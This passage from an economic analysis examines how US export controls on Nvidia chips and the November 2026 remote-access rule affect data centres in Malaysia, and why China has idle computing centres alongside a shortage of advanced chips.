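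The licence requirement of April 2025 covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips, neither of which had counted towards the 2023 limits. Nvidia told investors that it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but it booked $4.5 billion because it found other uses for some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. The charge did not include these lost sales.

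Nvidia could not easily sell the surplus elsewhere, because customers outside China could buy much better chips. An H100 does 6.7 times as much arithmetic as an H20 and draws 700 watts to the H20's 400, so it does nearly four times as much per watt. A data centre short of power would waste much of its electricity by running H20s. The H20 compares better in inference, which depends heavily on memory, because it has 96 gigabytes to the H100's 80. Even so, the H20 was worth most in China, the one large market where a US rule kept stronger chips out, and another US rule then closed that market to the H20 too.

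Nvidia later sold a small part of the stock it was writing off in May 2025, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company could neither sell nor repurpose it. Nvidia's filing for the next quarter shows about $650 million of H20 sales to one customer outside China, which allowed it to reverse $180 million, or 4%, of the original charge. The reversal is much smaller than the sales because it covers only the cost of the written-off stock that Nvidia sold.

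The US government also changed its mind, saying in July 2025 that it would grant licences for the H20. In August, officials asked for 15% of the revenue in return. But by then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, roughly 1% of their level in the quarter to April.

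### The H200 and the buyer's government

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export office, changed its policy on licences to export more powerful chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These include Nvidia's H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, which the US government had stopped only nine months earlier. A designer could not have predicted that sequence from the chips' performance, so making a weaker chip was poor protection against a change in policy.

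According to the law firm Pillsbury, the chips can be exported to China only if a laboratory in the United States tests samples of them, and shipments may not exceed half the volume that the seller ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. According to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, the US government takes a 25% cut, which it collects as a tariff when the chips arrive from factories in Taiwan for testing. If the tariff applies to the full price, Nvidia keeps 75 cents of each dollar, so a Chinese buyer must pay a third more than other customers for Nvidia to earn the same amount.

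Beijing had already ordered state-funded data centres to remove foreign chips, and it refused most deliveries. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s in the quarter to October 25, 2026, but it halted the sales in November. Either government could stop the trade, so a US licence alone was not enough. The Chinese government probably wants to protect the market for domestic chips, and that motive would remain even if Washington dropped every restriction.

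Nvidia stood to lose less on each unsold chip this time. The H200 is a standard product with buyers in many countries, so Nvidia can sell any that China turns away to other customers without redesigning them or paying the levy. While chips are scarce, it should not have to wait long for a buyer. Because the H200 has much lower asset specificity than the H20, the kind of political decision that can strand H20s may only redirect H200s to other buyers.

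### The 2025 quotas that never took effect

Countries that host data centres face a different risk, because buildings can't be moved. They first faced it on a large scale in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could receive advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect to be refused. All other countries, including Malaysia, were in the middle tier. The law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) explains that the bureau would normally approve licences for this tier.

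A quota limited those approvals, however. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives it as 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which a country could double by reaching an agreement with the US government. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 50,000 chips need 75 megawatts, so the basic quota for a whole country would not have filled the single 100-megawatt site in the previous section. Large American cloud companies could apply for authorisation to exceed the quota, so the threat was greatest for projects with local or Chinese owners.

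Investors in Malaysia had reason to worry, because developers there were planning far more capacity than the quota would fill, and a hall designed for AI chips loses much of its value without them. Most companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Building continued, and Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Because the quotas never applied, we can't tell how much capacity they would have stranded, but the episode shows that a forecast of stranding can fail simply because a government changes its policy.

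### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

Much of the demand in Malaysia came from a gap in the rules. Chinese companies could not import the best chips, but they could use them through remote access, by renting computing power in a data centre elsewhere. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces the legal basis to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The bureau repeated that view in 2014. A Malaysian company could therefore own the chips legally and rent them to a customer in Shanghai.

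Owning chips abroad was harder for a Chinese company than renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, states that companies with a Chinese parent have needed a licence since November 2023, wherever they are. Some had evidently been buying without one. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* points out that the guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had or to stop servicing them. If anything, the guidance made renting more attractive, because it was still legal to rent from a non-Chinese owner.

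### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States closed most of this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50). This interim final rule took effect on publication, on November 19, while the public could still comment. Its two main parts affect data centres differently.

| | Renting to restricted customers | Shipping to five countries |
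|---|---|---|
| **Where it applies** | Data centres anywhere outside the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| **When a licence is necessary** | When a site supplies more than 12 million TPP to restricted customers | For any advanced AI chip, whoever the final customer is |
| **Main exemption** | Recommendation systems for online shops and social media | Companies with a US headquarters or parent, if the exporter files reports |

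A restricted customer is any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers indirect access, so data centres have to check who owns their customers and, when a customer rents the chips on to others, who those others are.

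The threshold is low for a modern data centre. An H100-class chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

These would draw a little over one megawatt. Without a licence, a 100-megawatt site with 72,000 such chips could rent only about 1% of them to restricted customers. Newer chips use up the allowance faster. Nvidia's GB200 generation has a TPP of around 40,000 per chip, so 300 chips, or just over four racks, reach the limit.

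The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says sites count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The control still applies after the chips are delivered. An operator that buys chips for a Japanese customer and later rents them to a Chinese one needs a licence at that point, even if it was not the original buyer. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the control, because the rule sets no minimum share of American content.

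Shipments already on their way on November 19 had about 30 days to arrive. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". On that wording, the main threat to an existing site is being unable to buy its next chips. An operator with two-year-old equipment might keep its tenants for a while, but it could not replace that equipment. However, Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, and operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may well challenge them.

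The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It is less strict than its predecessor in one respect, because it sets no national quota and does not restrict most countries. But a Malaysian developer now needs a licence for every shipment of advanced chips unless the company receiving them is American.

### What can a data centre built for Chinese tenants do next?

The effect of export controls depends on whether a data centre already has its chips. An operator with chips installed needs only a new customer, but the owner of an empty data hall also needs chips, and obtaining them now requires permission.

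| What the owner has | Most promising next use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Rent them to a customer with no Chinese parent | Finding one quickly at a similar price |
| A finished hall without chips | Lease it to an American cloud company | The company may not want that site or its design |
| The same hall, with a local tenant | Help the tenant obtain chips | A US licence for the shipment |
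| Land and reserved power | Sell them or delay building | Penalties in the electricity contract |

Finding new tenants is the owner's best chance of keeping installed chips in use. The chips stay where they are and keep the same owner, so renting them to a Japanese or Malaysian company probably requires no new licence. Chips are scarce, so there should be demand. The new tenant may pay less, because it will know that the old one has to leave by February. Klein, Crawford and Alchian described this weak bargaining position. If rents hold steady, six idle months cost an owner an eighth of its remaining income when the chips have four years of life left. The owner should therefore accept a discount of up to about 12% from a tenant who can start at once, or a larger one if it expects rents to fall.

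American companies are the most valuable tenants for an empty data hall in Malaysia because their exemption lets them bring in chips without waiting for a licence. A landlord who attracts one may lose little. But the exemption also gives these companies bargaining power, since every landlord with a departing Chinese tenant will approach the same few. They are choosy about security too, and some may avoid a site where a company suspected of smuggling has operated.

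An owner can instead apply for a licence to keep its Chinese tenants, and the bureau promises to consider each application on its merits. This is more lenient than the January rule (Federal Register, 2026), which keeps a presumption of refusal for exports to Chinese-owned users outside China. As written, the rules give a Chinese company a better chance of permission to rent chips in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres, than to own them there. The chance of permission to rent a large cluster may still be small, because the new rule's stated purpose is to stop such companies training advanced models. The bureau has not yet shown how it will decide, and a tenant may leave before that is clear.

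Some Chinese customers can stay without a licence. The exemption for recommendation systems covers much of what shopping and video apps do, and industry sources told Mustaffa that Malaysian sites also host social media and e-commerce. An operator that relies on the exemption will have to know what its tenant is running, which is difficult because the same chips can rank videos in the evening and train a language model overnight. Operators can also rent out less than the threshold at each site. This suits inference much better than training, because a company can divide inference among several small clusters.

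Replacing the chips is the hardest option. The rule applies to a controlled category of US-technology chips. A weak model like the H20 appears to fall outside it on the usual performance measures, but Chinese tenants can already get weak chips at home and have little reason to rent them abroad. Chinese-made accelerators would reduce dependence on Nvidia but would still be exposed to US law. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The November rule also makes it harder for factories to produce advanced chips for designers in restricted countries. An owner who replaces its chips must also sell the old ones, adapt the racks and cooling, and persuade customers to rewrite their software.

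The loss may fall on several companies. In a typical arrangement, one company owns the building, a second owns the chips and rents space in it, and a Chinese technology group rents the chips from the second. If the Chinese group leaves, the chip owner loses its income immediately. The landlord still receives rent for as long as the chip owner can pay, so a long lease may make the landlord look secure even when its tenant is at risk of bankruptcy.

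### Falling shares, cancelled plans and empty halls

Shares in Malaysian data-centre companies fell on November 17, the day after the rule became public. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that MN Holdings was down 19.35% at its lowest point that day. MN Holdings builds substations and lays cables, so its income depends on new projects rather than on rent from finished data centres. The fall therefore suggests that investors expected less construction, but it is weak evidence about existing data centres.

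The largest estimate of damage so far comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of its work. The permanent loss could be much smaller, because delayed contracts may still go ahead. The $12.58 billion equals a little over five years of revenue for one 100-megawatt site at the opening rate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect. Losing that much would be serious for the companies involved, but it is small beside Malaysia's plans. The country's trade minister said in early November that its 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts.

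An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He gave no calculation, but he said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity before they had customers, half of it for Chinese clients, because the likely profit outweighed the penalty for not using it. If he is right, much of the lost capacity will have existed only in contracts and plans. Cancelling a hall before construction starts strands no building, but the local utility may have already paid for new lines and substations to serve it.

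Lenders are also becoming more careful. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said that money had not left the market but that projects with mainly Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. Tighter lending could prevent stranding by stopping doubtful projects early, but it could also strand a data centre if the developer has built the shell and can't borrow enough to finish.

A separate measure, the US trade blacklist, poses the clearest threat to equipment already in use. On November 24 the United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, and six related companies to the list. US and Singapore authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Malaysia's government then asked operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted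 firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of the seven, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese group Alibaba at a Johor site owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If YTL follows the request, those chips will have to stop running or change hands while they still work. YTL could then offer the space and power to a new tenant, so the chip owner would have the harder problem.

None of these reports describes a data hall that has already emptied because of the November rule, which is unsurprising since operators have until February to obtain licences. Vacancy figures from before then will be a poor measure of the rule's effect, because a data centre that is busy in January could still lose half its customers a month later.

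Malaysia has too much at stake to defy Washington. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and its trade minister has told operators to follow the US rule on AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A week earlier, he said that Malaysia might pass a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law would add to operators' costs, but it might also protect their investment. Under the US rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter export rules, so without such a law, a responsible operator could lose its chip supply because other operators break the rule.

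SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies to train more models at home and run finished ones abroad, closer to foreign users. Running them abroad would probably require licences or many small, separate clusters, because the threshold applies to inference as well as training. If companies make this shift, the large connected halls that suit training will lose more Chinese demand than smaller sites near cities.

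### The case for the rule

The argument for the rule is that a ban on shipping chips achieves little if the same customer can rent them. A Chinese laboratory can train a model as well in Johor as in Beijing if the connection is secure and the chips are fast. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that such models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. On this view, the rule is meant to remove Chinese tenants, and the security benefit justifies any data halls left empty.

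The licence requirement for the five countries addresses smuggling rather than legal renting. In December 2025, an American investigation broke up a network that had moved more than $160 million of Nvidia chips to China, according to Centre Law Group. SemiAnalysis believes the total is far larger, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, or about a million chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. If that estimate is roughly right, checks on buyers in Southeast Asia have failed badly, and a requirement to license shipments in advance is easier to defend.

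Critics object to both the rule's origin and its effects. The bureau, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen such a rule written outside the bureau. This may help explain why parts of the policy surprised the industry, though it doesn't make the policy wrong. A more substantial objection is that Chinese companies shut out of American chips abroad will spend the money on Chinese ones at home. Huang made much the same argument about the H20. The objection is strongest if Chinese factories can produce enough good chips to replace what the companies were renting, because the rule then mostly moves business to China. Otherwise, it slows Chinese AI development.

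The speed of the change also harms developers. Between January 2025 and November 2026, a developer in Malaysia faced a quota, its withdrawal, new guidance on Chinese owners, and then a licence requirement for almost every advanced chip. A hall takes a year or more to build and 15 years to pay off, so no developer could have planned for all four changes. Longer notice would have let owners replace their tenants gradually, but it would also have given Chinese laboratories time to finish large training runs on the chips the rule was meant to deny them. The bureau can still use licences to reduce the damage, for example by letting an operator keep a Chinese tenant's inference work while it looks for other customers.

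## Why has China had idle data centres and a compute shortage at once?

In 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no chips in the company's cloud were idle. Yet more than half of China's 500 or so AI computing centres are vacant, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Both can be true because companies like Alibaba need large, fast clusters of advanced chips, while many of the vacant centres have weak chips, few chips or no customers. US export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, but the country had a problem with vacant data centres before the controls began.

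### A plan to move computing west

China's government launched Eastern Data, Western Compute in February 2022 to shift computing from the crowded east to inland regions with cheap power. Inland data centres handle work that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis, while the east keeps services that need fast responses, as Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* explains. Four of the programme's eight hubs are in poorer inland regions: Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia.

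Western solar projects can sell power for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to ASPI Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. For a site that draws 100 megawatts all year, the widest gap is worth:

100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.24 yuan ≈ 210 million yuan, or $31 million

Based on Epoch AI's US figures, a site of that size full of new chips costs about $850 million a year. Cheap power saves less than 4% of that, so the saving would disappear if a western location left the chips idle for two extra weeks a year. The saving matters more for older or simpler servers, which cost less to buy per kilowatt they use.

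The programme was partly a response to vacant racks. *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (杨 and 何, 2022) reports that Wang Jiandong of the State Information Centre, a government think tank, said filling inland racks was one of the programme's starting points. But the programme also set off more building, and within weeks of the launch, the hub city of Qingyang in Gansu planned 150,000 new racks by the end of 2023.

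The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), a national plan from the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, put more weight on AI. It set a 2025 goal of 300 exaflops of computing power, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. AI computing was to make up 35% of this, or 105 exaflops, and the country was to have 50 AI computing centres. By the end of 2025, China had 1,590 exaflops of AI computing, about 15 times the implied goal, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Part of the gap may come from a change in how officials count, because the same chip can do several times more operations per second on shorter numbers. China also has roughly ten times as many AI centres as planned, though the definitions of a centre may differ too.

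### Why local officials kept building

Beijing wanted to make China self-reliant in computing despite foreign restrictions. Huxiu's September commentary argues that local officials needed something visible to show for this, and that a data centre suited them because they could report its cost, racks and theoretical speed, and hold an opening ceremony. Companies judge a centre by its cost per unit of useful work, but that did not affect how officials were assessed. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 name AI as a priority in their latest five-year plans.

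Security rivalry can produce computing capacity with little security value. For example, a small cluster that a county builds counts towards a national goal even if no laboratory or ministry would ever use it.

Finance added to the incentive to build. Huxiu's commentary *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (July 2026) compares the boom to property development. A computing centre counts as an asset of the state-owned company that builds it, can attract policy funds and bank credit, and might later go into an investment trust. The company can look for customers after it has built the centre. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* links the boom to the property slump after 2020, which increased the pressure to find new sources of growth.

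A project manager told Reuters that many investors had assumed the government and state-owned firms would buy the computing power (Malay Mail, 2025). A chip start-up employee quoted in Che's *Tech war* said local governments gave little thought to how a centre would operate once it was finished.

The amount of public money involved is uncertain. Malay Mail's report counts 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in 2024, ten times the 2023 figure, and another 12.4 billion in roughly the first half of 2025, less than $6 billion in total. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* cites a later Reuters review that found more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021. The extra years can't plausibly explain such a difference, so the two reviews probably counted different kinds of project.

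President Xi Jinping has criticised the rush into fashionable industries, among which he named AI and computing power. "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" he asked, according to ASPI Strategist. But the building has continued. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a coastal town in Guangdong that in July 2026 announced a 100-billion-yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on a barren island.

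### What do the utilisation figures measure?

The best-known figure is that up to 80% of China's new AI computing capacity was unused. MIT Technology Review reported it in March 2025, citing Chinese media. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* repeats it and adds that builders launched more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, of which over 150 were operating. By 2026, a JPMorgan report had cited an estimate that up to 80% of all data centres in China might be idle. Huxiu's July commentary rejects this broader estimate because it counts ordinary web hosting and supercomputers together with AI centres.

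| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | New AI capacity in early 2025, on no stated measure | EMARKETER |
| 20–30% used | Data centres in 2025, as estimated by four people on no stated measure | Malay Mail |
| About 30% used | Average use of computing power across AI centres | Huxiu, July |
| 36.8% used | Chip-hours used in 2025, out of those supplied | Huxiu, September |
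| Under 50%, then under 30% | Racks filled at one western AI centre, then use of the servers in them | Huxiu, July |
| Under 5% used | Ordinary processors (CPUs) in privately held servers, reported in 2024 | Che |

ASPI Strategist, like many reports, compares the 20–30% figure with an official target of 60%. *三年行动计划出台 新型数据中心建设强调提高算力与绿色发展* (杨, 2021) describes the 2021 plan that set this target for average utilisation by the end of 2023. But Chinese officials define a data centre's utilisation as the share of its racks that are in use, according to *名词解释*, a Beijing municipal government glossary. A data centre could therefore meet the target with chips that do very little work. If the 20–30% refers to how hard the chips work, it isn't comparable with the target.

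Vacant racks also cost the owner much less than unrented chips, because the owner has usually not bought chips for them. Computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost of a full site.

Processor use can be low even when nearly every chip has a job. Wu said almost none of Alibaba's chips were idle, yet Li and colleagues measured median processor use of only 6% on the company's chips serving live users.

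If fewer than half the racks at the western AI centre in the table are full, and the servers in them are less than 30% used, the centre delivers under 15% of its planned computing. It has about 1,000 chips and costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run. The operating cost would be about $0.50 per chip-hour at full use, but is more than $3.30 at 15%. A low price would attract customers but would not cover the centre's costs until it had many of them.

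The most precise-looking figure, 36.8%, comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, which counted 1.4 billion chip-hours used out of 3.8 billion supplied. But that supply equals only 434,000 chips available for a year, and Alibaba alone had 155,410 in the cluster that Li and colleagues studied. Official figures also imply that China had about 790 exaflops of AI computing in mid-2025. If 434,000 chips provided all of it, the average chip would be about six times as fast as Nvidia's H20. Either CAICT's figure leaves out much of the country's capacity or the official total is too high.

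A count of vacant centres can mislead as well, because a county's small cluster counts the same as a giant site. According to ministry data in Huxiu's July commentary, the eight national hubs hold more than 80% of China's AI computing power. The hundreds of centres elsewhere share less than a fifth, so most centres could be vacant while most of the computing power was in use. The hubs have vacant halls too, so this concentration does not show that the overall problem is small.

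Some centres may also have been idle because they were too new to have found customers. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, so nearly two thirds of it was less than a year old. The 80% estimate predates most of this growth and is a poor guide to the situation today.

### Where the shortage is

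China's large technology companies are short of computing power despite rapid spending. Everlyn and colleagues report that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double a year earlier. All three spent more cash than they brought in. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it.

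Everlyn and colleagues also find high vacancy and fierce price competition among landlords. They trace this combination to landlords having built mainly for many small customers. A company that wants a whole building for AI can't use spare racks scattered across a dozen older buildings instead.

Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, similarly finds a shortage of advanced computing while some lower- and mid-tier capacity is underused. Chinese factories can't quickly fill the gap. Huxiu's September commentary estimates that the chipmaker SMIC can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 on its most advanced line, against demand for at least 4.2 million.

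At the November 2026 conference reported by Yicai Global, Zheng Zheng described mismatches between computing supply and demand in chip type, time and place. Training needs large clusters, while inference can use small groups of chips. Customers compete for capacity at busy hours and leave it idle at others, and no off-peak discount encourages them to spread the work out. Places with cheap power lack customers, and power is short where the customers are. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business told the same conference that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. He has an interest in saying so because Tencent sells computing, but spending by Tencent and its rivals supports the general point that demand is outgrowing supply.

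### Why the idle centres don't meet the demand

Some owners bought equipment mainly because its price was rising, and were left with it when demand fell short. At the peak, an Nvidia H100 cost up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on the black market, according to TechSpot. By early 2025, one person in the trade knew of two projects that were selling surplus chips. "Everyone seems to be selling, but there aren't many buyers," he said. Advanced chips have since become scarce again, so owners of H100s have probably found buyers more easily than owners of weaker chips.

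Distance from users adds little physical delay, though it is a common explanation for the idle data centres. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a signal crosses 2,000 kilometres in about 10 milliseconds. The 2023 plan allows hub networks one and a half times the theoretical delay, or 15 milliseconds over that distance. A chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, so its users would not notice an extra 15 milliseconds, though a financial trader might.

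Poor connections are a better explanation. Many remote centres had still not met an official 20-millisecond limit on delay by mid-2025, the project manager told Reuters. ASPI Strategist adds that some western regions struggled to hire skilled staff and lacked the fibre to move large amounts of data, which raised operators' costs. Inland sites can do well with good links, as Inner Mongolia has. China Daily puts its delay to Beijing at no more than 5 milliseconds, and 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have moved there.

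Software is a harder problem. Most AI developers know CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools for its chips. Chinese chips can often run the same models, but a customer may have to rewrite and tune code and retrain engineers, which can cost more than a cheap rental saves. Mixing chip brands adds to the difficulty. Huxiu's July commentary estimates that 1,000 chips with poor links and scheduling may do less work than 200 well-tuned ones.

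Demand also changed after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in early 2025. Many businesses decided they did not need to train a large model of their own, which hurt centres that had planned to rent out chips for training. According to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), training a large general model takes a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips, but small and medium-sized centres can adapt existing models or run them for users. By this account, a 1,000-chip centre has lost little by missing the training market, because it was always too small for the most demanding work, but it still needs customers who can use its chips.

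### How much do export controls explain?

Export controls explain much of the shortage, because they keep the best foreign chips out and limit the equipment Chinese factories can buy to make their own. They explain less of the idleness, because vacant inland racks were already a concern in February 2022, before the United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China that October.

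| Cause | What it leaves idle | Would free access to Nvidia chips help? |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative building | Centres with no customers | Hardly |
| Poor connections | Remote data halls | Only with work that can wait |
| Mixed chips and software | Chinese chips that are hard to use | New chips would replace them |
| Less demand for training | Mid-sized training clusters | Hardly |
| Export controls | Good halls without advanced chips | Yes |

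The amount of computing that Chinese companies rent abroad roughly indicates how much the controls matter. Everlyn and colleagues expect the largest companies' overseas leases to double between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts now. China has 24 gigawatts at home. If a quarter of that were vacant, moving all the computing leased overseas to China would fill only a third of the vacant capacity. The effect could be larger, since the lease figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that these companies rent from Western cloud providers. It could also be smaller, because some of the overseas capacity serves foreign users and would stay abroad.

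The export controls have probably caused more idleness indirectly. They strengthened Beijing's case for self-reliance, which encouraged local building, and they pushed buyers towards chips that few developers knew how to use. Nobody has measured these effects. Some of Beijing's own choices in response to the controls also left good foreign chips unused.

### The order to remove foreign chips

In late 2025 Chinese regulators told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. The sources did not know whether the order covered the whole country. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the order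 could affect many private companies too.

The 30% threshold probably limited the direct loss, because chips usually arrive late in construction and few projects below the threshold would have had many. If the rules allowed a sale, any chips those projects did have could be valuable to a private Chinese company not covered by the order, so they would be misplaced rather than stranded.

The buildings face a longer wait because a developer who planned for Nvidia chips must find Chinese ones in a market where demand far exceeds supply, and may have to redesign the racks and cooling. Reuters learned of one project, a private company's data centre in a north-western province, that was suspended before construction began. Other projects stopped at the same stage, but Reuters does not name them or say how many there were. These projects left no idle buildings, though their owners may have lost the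 money they spent on planning and the power they had reserved.

A state-funded centre that opens with Chinese chips under the order is less exposed to changes in US policy, but it will suit fewer customers until the chips' software improves. A former manager at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, quoted by Che, said that companies that wanted to use foreign models had to look for Nvidia chips outside government-owned centres.

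### Limits, subsidies and vouchers

Beijing has repeatedly tried to slow construction where racks are vacant. The 2023 plan called for closer scrutiny of new projects in regions with less than 50% of racks occupied. In July 2024, the government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* ruled out new large data centres, in principle, in any city where centres more than a year old were less than half full. It also set a national target of 60% rack occupancy by the end of 2025.

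A rule based on racks is easy to check, but operators can easily meet it with equipment that does little computing. Another weakness of the 2024 plan was that it told local authorities to speed up energy reviews for AI centres that fitted the national strategy, so officials could treat doubtful projects as urgent.

In 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planner, tightened its review of projects planned after March 20 and barred local governments from small computing projects. It also intended to require projects to have a contract with a buyer for their computing power and to meet a minimum rate of use. A contract is better evidence of demand than a count of racks, although a state-owned company could sign one as a favour. Developers were already cancelling more projects, with Reuters finding over 100 cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with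 11 in all of 2023. But the limits had not ended the boom by mid-2026, when nearly 400 more AI centres were planned or under construction.

Electricity subsidies help owners of Chinese chips more than they help attract customers. Since November 2025, data centres with domestic chips have been eligible for up to 50% off their power bills, according to ASPI Strategist. At Inner Mongolia's price of about $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts uses less than $0.08 of electricity an hour, so the full discount saves its owner about $0.04 an hour. That can offset the extra power cost of a chip that needs twice as much electricity for the same work, but it doesn't cover a customer's cost of rewriting software. ASPI Strategist treats the subsidy as further evidence of weak demand, though it could equally be a way to make Chinese chips competitive while demand is strong.

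Compute vouchers, which local governments introduced in 2023, lower the price for customers. They can help small companies try an unfamiliar chip, and some may keep using it. But Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer better terms than poorer western cities, so the vouchers tend to draw work away from the places with the most vacant space. They can also raise utilisation by subsidising work that is worth less than it costs.

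Tax creates a similar conflict between regions. When an eastern company sends its computing west, its home city may lose output and tax revenue. Wang suggested in 2022 that the two regions share both, and the 2024 plan encouraged eastern and western areas to form partnerships. Without such an arrangement, an eastern mayor has good reason to build a local data centre even when a western one has spare capacity.

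### Can a national network use the spare capacity?

The most ambitious remedy is a national network that would let customers buy spare computing power wherever it is. *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (Gong, 2025) describes a ministry plan to set common standards by 2026. Officials aim to connect public computing power across the country by 2028. Customers would state how much computing and network capacity a job needed, and the network would assign the job to a site.

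Provinces have connected to the national computing platform quickly. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reported the first ten connections in August 2025. China Daily reported that by September 2026 the platform was extending to all 31 provincial-level regions on the Chinese mainland, and its marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and over 200 suppliers. These figures show that companies have signed up, but not how much computing they have bought or whether idle centres have become busier.

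The network should work best for jobs that are small, can wait and don't depend on one type of chip. A company could process a batch of documents overnight in Gansu, for example. The network is little help with training a large model, which needs its chips close together. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* reports another obstacle, which is that Nvidia and Huawei chips use different software. A scheduling system can find a free Huawei chip, but someone still has to make the customer's program run on it.

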